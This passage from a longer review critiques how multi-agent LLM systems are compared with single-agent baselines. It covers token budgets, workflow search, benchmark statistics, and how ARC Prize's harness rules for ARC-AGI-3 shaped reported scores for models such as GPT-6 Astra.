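The paper concludes that a single agent is the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except 100 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, that conclusion depends on which single prompt is used as the baseline. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the standard single call 41.9%. A longer single prompt, which asked the model to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, scored 45.5%. Using the longer prompt as the baseline reduces debate's lead from 5.1 points to 1.5. The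 longer prompt is not a better baseline in general, since it lowered Qwen3's score on the same questions from 27.1% to 24.8%.

The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. Qwen3's score of 26.0% with 1,000 tokens has a reported 95% interval of 26.0% to 27.1%, but sampling error on 1,175 questions would give a margin of about 2.5 points on either side. Small differences between designs may therefore be less certain than they appear in the paper.

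### The budget requested and the budget used

A thinking budget is usually an upper limit, and models often stop well below it. Results from open models, such as Qwen3's on MuSiQue, show how much this can matter.

| Design | Tokens used with a limit of 1,000 | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used with a limit of 10,000 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 916 | 26.0 | 1,462 | 27.1 |
| Sequential | 907 | 22.9 | 1,811 | 23.1 |
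| Debate | 1,000 | 22.4 | 4,465 | 24.4 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 19.7 | 6,230 | 24.5 |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, all four designs used nearly the same number, so this is the fairest test of the architecture. With a limit of 10,000, the ensemble used more than four times as many tokens as the single call and still scored lower. The near-ties in the earlier averages at the 10,000 limit are therefore between designs that used different amounts of compute.

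The problem is worse with hosted models. Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the reported usage for a single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687 tokens, but the displayed reasoning came to about 359. With a budget of 1,000, the displayed reasoning from the sequential team was about twice as long as that from the single call. An outside researcher cannot tell which of these counts best reflects the computation. Tran and Kiela match the requested budgets because that is all they can control.

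This probably explains much of the teams' success with 100 tokens. On that budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was about 84 thinking tokens for a single call, but more than 300 for debate. Google sets a minimum budget for some models, and several calls at the minimum can add up to more than 100 tokens. Averaged over the two open models, where the researchers could enforce the limit, debate's lead over the single call shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.2.

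Asking for a token budget in the prompt is even less reliable. In one example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a prompt asked for 50 tokens and the model produced 86.

A count of thinking tokens also leaves out the prompts. Each agent in a team has to read the question, its instructions and often the other agents' messages. Providers charge for that text, and Wang and colleagues include it in their totals. By that measure, the teams in these experiments were more expensive than their thinking budgets indicate.

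### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela support their results with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer and C everything a single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning. Let M be a message that an agent writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises.

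The same holds for the lowest possible error rate. Suppose a second agent can answer from M with an error rate of 30%. An agent that has C could write M itself and then follow the second agent's procedure, so it can also achieve 30%, and perhaps do better by using details that M omits.

This result applies to the best possible use of C, and real models may fall well short of that. They overlook facts in long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones, so a short message may be more useful to them than the full record. The inequality also compares a message only with the text it was derived from. A team of agents may produce reasoning that a single call would never have written, and the inequality cannot determine which is better.

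To test the first of these limits, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's written reasoning before the model gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single call scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single call 20.0%. Masking 70% of the text also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting text or inserting irrelevant sentences did not, even at the heaviest levels.

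The reversal fits the theory but is small, at about 30 questions out of 1,175. The team may also have had an advantage in this test, because the damage affected the agents' private reasoning but not the messages between them.

### Who found the workflow?

Matching compute does not remove the difference in design effort between a multi-agent system and a single prompt. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, provide a way to study that difference separately. They point out that most multi-agent systems use the same model for every agent, so one model can play all the roles in turn within a single conversation.

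In theory, if a program sends the same model the same text at every step, with the same sampling settings, it makes no difference whether we call it one agent or five. The version Xu and colleagues built differs slightly, because each role receives the whole conversation so far. This version is also cheaper in principle, because the model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already processed. They could use GPT-4o mini only through OpenAI's API, so they estimated the saving for that model.

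They took their workflows from two search programs, the existing AFlow and their own variant, OneFlow, which is also designed to keep costs down.

1. The program starts with a plain single call and tests it on validation questions, which make up 20% of the dataset.
2. It selects one of the workflows tested so far, usually one with a high score.
3. A stronger model, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, studies the workflow's errors and writes a revised version. In OneFlow, a second model call then reviews the revision to reduce its cost.
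4. The program tests the new workflow on the validation questions and records the result. It repeats the last three steps for 20 rounds.

GPT-4o mini then ran the finished workflows.

| Score (%), GPT-4o mini | MBPP (code) | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.6 | 87.0 | 51.3 | 71.1 |
| CoT | 73.3 | 87.1 | 50.9 | 71.2 |
| CoT with self-consistency | 71.9 | 92.6 | 37.7 | 67.3 |
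| AFlow, separate agents | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 |

On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, OneFlow's workflow beat the CoT baseline by 7.8 points with separate agents and by 8.1 with the roles combined in one conversation. Separate agents contributed nothing to the lead, so it came from the workflow. On HotpotQA, however, combining the roles lowered AFlow's score by 3.7 points.

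More compute alone can't explain the MBPP result either. Running OneFlow with separate agents cost $0.07, while self-consistency cost $0.18 and scored 9.2 points lower. The likely cause is the search, in which a stronger model repeatedly revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong. The CoT prompt had no validation questions, revisions or help from Claude.

The comparison lacks a single prompt that Claude has revised for 20 rounds on the same questions. OneFlow tends to find workflows with few agents and long instructions, so one well-written prompt might achieve much of the gain. The automatic prompt optimisers covered earlier could have produced this baseline. Without it, the 8-point gain reflects the search as a whole, and nobody can tell how much of it required a workflow with more than one step.

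The self-consistency baseline also looks faulty. On MATH, it scored 13.6 points below the plain prompt, although voting normally raises scores on mathematics. MATH answers can be written in several equivalent forms, which could have split the vote. Xu and colleagues also state that they ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, which should make the five samples nearly identical. Neither explanation is certain, and the second does not fit the large gain on GSM8K.

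That gain shows how much a working vote can narrow the apparent gap. On GSM8K, OneFlow in one conversation leads CoT by 6.2 points but self-consistency by only 0.7. On MATH, the same workflow leads the plain prompt by 2.8 points and self-consistency by 16.4. A paper that reported only the self-consistency comparison on MATH would greatly exaggerate the value of the workflow, even though self-consistency is supposedly the stronger baseline.

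Another baseline in the same table, MultiPersona, has the same average scores as CoT on five of six datasets. This is probably a copying error, so MultiPersona's scores add little to the comparison.

Xu and colleagues also used AFlow to design workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On DROP, a reading test, the mixed system scored 85.5 and AFlow with GPT-4o mini alone scored 83.1. But a OneFlow workflow that used only Haiku scored 87.5. The baseline for a system that mixes models should include the strongest of them, because compared with a weaker one, the mixture would look useful even if the whole gain came from the stronger model.

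### Small models that beat a larger one

A much larger collection of workflows seems to show a bigger advantage for teams. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects every workflow that AFlow tried in about 1,700 runs on logic puzzles, a total of 28,568 after the removal of faulty workflows and four unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, carried them out with at most 20 calls per puzzle, and a program checked the answers.

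On a puzzle called Natural Language Navigation, GPT-5.4 solved 10.0% of the problems in one shot. The paper gives the workflows' mean score as 89.1%, even though they used only the smaller models. But another table in the paper gives a mean of 56.1% for all workflows on that puzzle, and the same discrepancy appears for other puzzles.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4, one shot | GPT-5.4-mini, one shot | All workflows | Headline workflow mean | Best workflow |
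|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Language Navigation | 10.0 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 89.1 | 100 |
| Stack Permutation | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.8 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Magic Square | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 35.9 | 65.0 |
| Sudoku | 58.3 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 44.3 | 100 |
| Zebra Logic | 51.7 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 37.7 | 100 |

The headline figure of 89.1% is probably an average over the best workflow from each search. If so, those workflows were selected on test data, because the same 20 problems at each difficulty level were used both to guide the search and to compute the final scores. Even if all 20 workflows in a search had a true accuracy of 56%, the best of them could score about 77% by chance on so few problems. Some workflows are better than others, but the reported average is still likely to be too high.

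The choice of average also changes the overall result. By the headline means, the workflows beat GPT-5.4's single attempt on 19 of the 26 puzzles. By the means over all workflows, GPT-5.4 wins on 17. Many of the discarded designs were so bad that nobody would use them, so this second comparison understates how well workflows perform. A fair estimate would take the best workflow from each search and test it on new problems.

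Cadet and colleagues do not report the prompt or reasoning setting for the single-attempt baseline. On the navigation puzzle, GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller version, which suggests a problem with the answer format or too little reasoning. If the model answered without reasoning, the study compared up to 20 calls with a single direct answer. A single call at high reasoning effort might close much of the gap.

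Even so, 56.1% is far above the 15.0% that the better of the two worker models achieved alone, and selecting the best workflow cannot explain that difference. The workflows clearly helped on this puzzle, but the corpus does not show whether the gain came from collaboration or from better instructions and more computation.

More expensive workflows tended to score higher. Those consisting only of a chain of single-agent calls averaged 9% across the puzzles and cost about $0.05 per set of 20 problems. Debates averaged 17% at $0.09, and workflows in which agents took turns writing to a shared document averaged 25% at $0.20. Longer prompts were also associated with better results. On searches that Cadet and colleagues had set aside, workflows with longer-than-median prompts scored 11.8 points higher on the typical puzzle, almost as large a difference as the 13.5 points associated with a shared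 document.

### When the task needs tools

The experiments so far mostly involve questions that a model can answer from its own knowledge and reasoning. Teams might be more useful for longer tasks, where they can search for different things at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. The baseline was a single agent rather than a single CoT call. It could revise its plan and had the same tools and task prompts as the teams.

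They compared four kinds of team. Independent agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, decentralised ones discuss the task with each other, and hybrid teams do both. The table gives average success rates on four of the six benchmarks.

| Success rate (%) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
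| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

On financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8% (28.2 percentage points) higher than the single agent's. On planning, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The paper describes one task in which a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. On software repair and command-line tasks, teams ranged from 2% better to 19% worse, but these tests had only 20 tasks each.

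Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, though the decentralised team improved on a single-agent score of 62.9% for office tasks. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a baseline of 35% leaves room for a relative gain of 186%, while a baseline of 63% leaves room for only 59%. If the single agent's score is low because of a poor prompt, as in many of the earlier cases, a team may gain by avoiding the same problem.

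Kim and colleagues matched compute by giving single agents and teams the same maximum number of total iterations, but they still reported overhead, relative to the single agent, of 58% for independent agents, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid ones. If this overhead reflects additional computation, the teams' losses on planning are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite having more resources. Their gains on financial analysis are harder to interpret, because the additional computation may explain them.

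The agents in the independent teams never exchanged a message, yet these teams scored about 57% higher than the single agent on financial analysis. That is a gain of about 20 points, compared with 28 for the best team, so most of the improvement on that benchmark did not require the agents to communicate. It may have come from making several attempts at the same task, which a single model with one prompt could also do.

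## ARC-AGI-3 and the rules for testing a model without custom software

A model playing a game for hundreds of moves depends more on its harness, the software around it, than a model answering exam questions does. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, set rules for testing models on such games with as little harness as possible. By September it was publishing two scores for the same model that differed by 37 points.

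### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of turn-based puzzle games meant to be unlike any existing ones. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition.

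The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let h be roughly the median number of actions among people who completed a level at first sight, and a the number the model took. Then

level score = (h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating h. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and no game can score above 100%. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%.

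Squaring makes the score very sensitive to anything that makes the model take more actions. If a poor harness causes a model to take twice as many actions as people do on every level, the model scores 25% even if it finishes every game.

### One prompt and no tools

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that it should reply with an action. The prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.5%.

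ARC Prize wanted to exclude human effort from the score. A programmer who knows the public games can write the solutions into the software, and ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A programmer who knows only the general format can still add strategies for such games. In both cases the score would partly measure the programmer's intelligence. The people at ARC Prize's testing centre had no preparation, and ARC Prize wanted to test models under the same condition.

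The rule could cover only software outside the model. ARC Prize acknowledged that a provider might run tools behind its API, where nobody else could see them.

### The harness test with Claude Opus 4.6

ARC Prize supported its rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses aimed at three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness built by a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, compared with 0.0% without a harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

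TR87 is not among the three games ARC Prize lists as targets. If the researchers had not seen it, their harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead described the two results as coming from a known environment and an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize likewise concluded that performance on seen environments does not carry over to unseen ones.

The Duke team's overall score also points to some transfer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists their agent at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Perfect scores on the three target games would contribute 12 points, so the agent must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The team reported this score itself and may have improved the harness after the experiment.

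The experiment shows that software built around a few games can be useless on others, so a high score on one game is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the next. The experiment is less informative about general-purpose harnesses. ARC Prize attributed the 97.1% to a handcrafted strategy, but the main feature of Duke's harness let the model search the record of its own moves with Python code, so Opus 4.6 may have needed a better memory more than advice about the game.

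Later results with general-purpose software vary widely. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness with memory and code tools, and got 5.2% on the public games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software agents, reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 and basic file and command-line tools, according to its developers, though they also wrote a small program that saves each board to a file the model can search. The community leaderboard doesn't list the model used for the OpenClaw score, so the difference could come from the model rather than the harness.

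Hand-made additions can also make a model perform worse. ARC Prize (2026) reported on a competition whose three winning entries ran open models of about 30 billion parameters. The first-place team found that hand-crafted tools hurt their model's play, and the third-place entry had its best run with all its additions switched off.

### What the plain harness left out

Problems with the shared prompt appeared within three months. GPT and Gemini models replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models also included their reasoning. The harness carried replies forward, so models that gave only an action had no notes to use later. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) announced a new prompt that explicitly states that models can carry information forward. ARC Prize did not re-test the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so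 their scores come from a different prompt than later scores.

A larger problem emerged in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had just announced a record of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. OpenAI's engineers examined their model's games and published what they found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). By their account, the official harness worked roughly like this (the details of the game are invented):

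1. The harness sends the board. The model reasons privately and works out that one key rotates a shape, which probably has to match a pattern in the corner.
2. The model replies with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness carries out the action and saves the reply and the new board.
3. For the next move, the harness sends the saved boards and replies but discards the private reasoning. The model can see which key it pressed, but not the plan behind it, so it has to interpret the game again.
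4. Once the saved text exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model can see about 42 boards. A late level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the model could lose sight of the start of a level before finishing it.

This harness is minimal in that it contains little code and no advice, but it discards the model's private reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to plan in that reasoning and keep it in the conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so discarding it removes information they normally have. A model that writes its plans in its visible replies loses much less under the same harness.

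The people in the testing centre also had an advantage because they kept their memory between moves. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for human and AI test-takers. A more elaborate harness would have come closer to that aim on memory than the minimal one did.

OpenAI ran the 25 public games again with two settings that its API offers to any customer. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting.

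ARC Prize had earlier studied low scores by reviewing 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's engineers followed up on that work and saw similarly poor play, but concluded that the harness had caused much of it. Replays alone can't easily show the cause, because a model with no record of its plans looks much like one that plans badly.

OpenAI's result did not show that its model was better than Anthropic's, because the scores being compared came from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's own scores on the two sets differed by 5.5 points.

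In a reply in the same article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings that all customers can use. He said that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

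ARC Prize applied this distinction in September by testing OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under two conditions. The Standard harness gives every provider the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, it used preserved reasoning and compaction, the two features OpenAI had recommended. The results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for the semi-private games.

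| Reasoning effort | Standard: score (%) and cost | Provider Adapter: score (%) and cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7, $26,098 | 98.6, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3, $37,317 | 98.4, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8, $40,705 | 99.9, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6, $48,090 | 98.4, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5, $38,166 | 98.0, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2, $49,791 | 96.7, $23,457 | 61.5 |

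The headline figures, 62.7% for about $26,000 and 99.9% for about $19,000, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At matching levels, the gap is 36 to 81 points. Reasoning effort hardly changes the score with the adapter but changes it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, so anyone testing only that harness would conclude that Astra's performance depends heavily on reasoning effort.

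Under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may reason in private instead, and the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, and it runs each configuration only once, so chance may also have contributed.

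The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning does not fully explain the gap between the harnesses. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter has nothing to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must explain the 61.5 points.

A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score close to 62.7%, so that score does not necessarily mean Astra failed a third of the games. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

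The two harnesses made it easy to exaggerate progress between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including one by The Next Web, a technology news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which reduces the improvement from 92 points to 55. The article's title is a little unfair because the 62.7% also came from a harness.

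Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 100% in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Some models score far lower, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 with 10.1%. The list has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches the adapter run, so the other scores near 100% may well come from adapters too. Someone who copies a baseline from this list cannot tell whether to compare it with Astra's 62.7% or 99.9%.

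### Identical conditions or the provider's settings

ARC Prize does not claim that the Standard harness brings out a model's best performance. It argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve these games with a simple interface, deciding for itself what to write down, just as people solve unfamiliar problems with pencil and paper. Astra partly did this by inventing a shorthand for its notes, in which one line could record the positions of several objects and the next few moves.

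The Standard harness also keeps providers from designing part of their own test. With adapters, a difference between two models may come from the companies' context software, and a developer without such features is at a disadvantage. Outsiders can read a model's visible notes, but they can't check what is in the reasoning state that OpenAI preserves between requests, or how much it contributes.

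OpenAI responds that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should choose the settings people use. The two settings at issue contain nothing about the games, and any customer can switch them on. They are also more efficient. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. By this argument, a company that judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its 7.8% score would have been misled about what it could buy.

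OpenAI has an interest in settings that triple its own score, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and found an even larger difference in points. A harder objection to the provider's settings is that the line between a model and its harness keeps changing. ARC Prize expects providers to build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their products, as OpenAI did with chain-of-thought prompting in o1. The same may be happening with compaction. The AI company Symbolica had already built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 in which subagents returned compressed summaries to save space. ARC Prize would count that as a custom harness, but it accepts a provider's own summaries as a setting.

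The Standard harness is a reasonable test of whether a model can manage its own notes, which is what ARC Prize wants to know. It is a poor baseline for most other purposes, because its scores reflect both a model's skill at the games and its ability to work without its usual memory. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also use shared prompts for their question-answering tests, but those tests don't require the model to remember anything from one question to the next.

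### Where ARC Prize draws the line now

ARC Prize's current testing policy allows both harnesses on the official leaderboard, with separate, labelled results. Tools such as code execution are off by default, and the published configuration must declare any exception. The policy excludes web search because a search could leak the semi-private games. It also caps a run at $10,000, although every Astra run cost more.

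A provider can manage the model's memory, but it cannot add a code interpreter without declaring it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter.

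Custom harnesses go on the community leaderboard. Submissions must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize reviews them only lightly and verifies very few. Teams test on the 25 public games, where three agents have scored 99% or more at costs of $400 to $3,000. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into its own "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%. A high score can therefore come from general methods or from knowledge of these games, and a reader has to inspect the code to find out which.

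The two leaderboards are also hard to compare because they use different games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting descriptions of which set is harder. It originally described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, and in June it used this to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. In its current policy, it describes the public games as harder. Without the same system's score on both sets, nobody can tell how much of a difference between the leaderboards comes from the games.

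Developers of a custom harness also have to choose a baseline. If a new harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% on the public games, it would score 46.7 points higher than the model did with the official harness, but only 21.7 points higher than it did with OpenAI's two settings. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the harness's designers added, because any customer could have gained the other 25 points by changing those settings.
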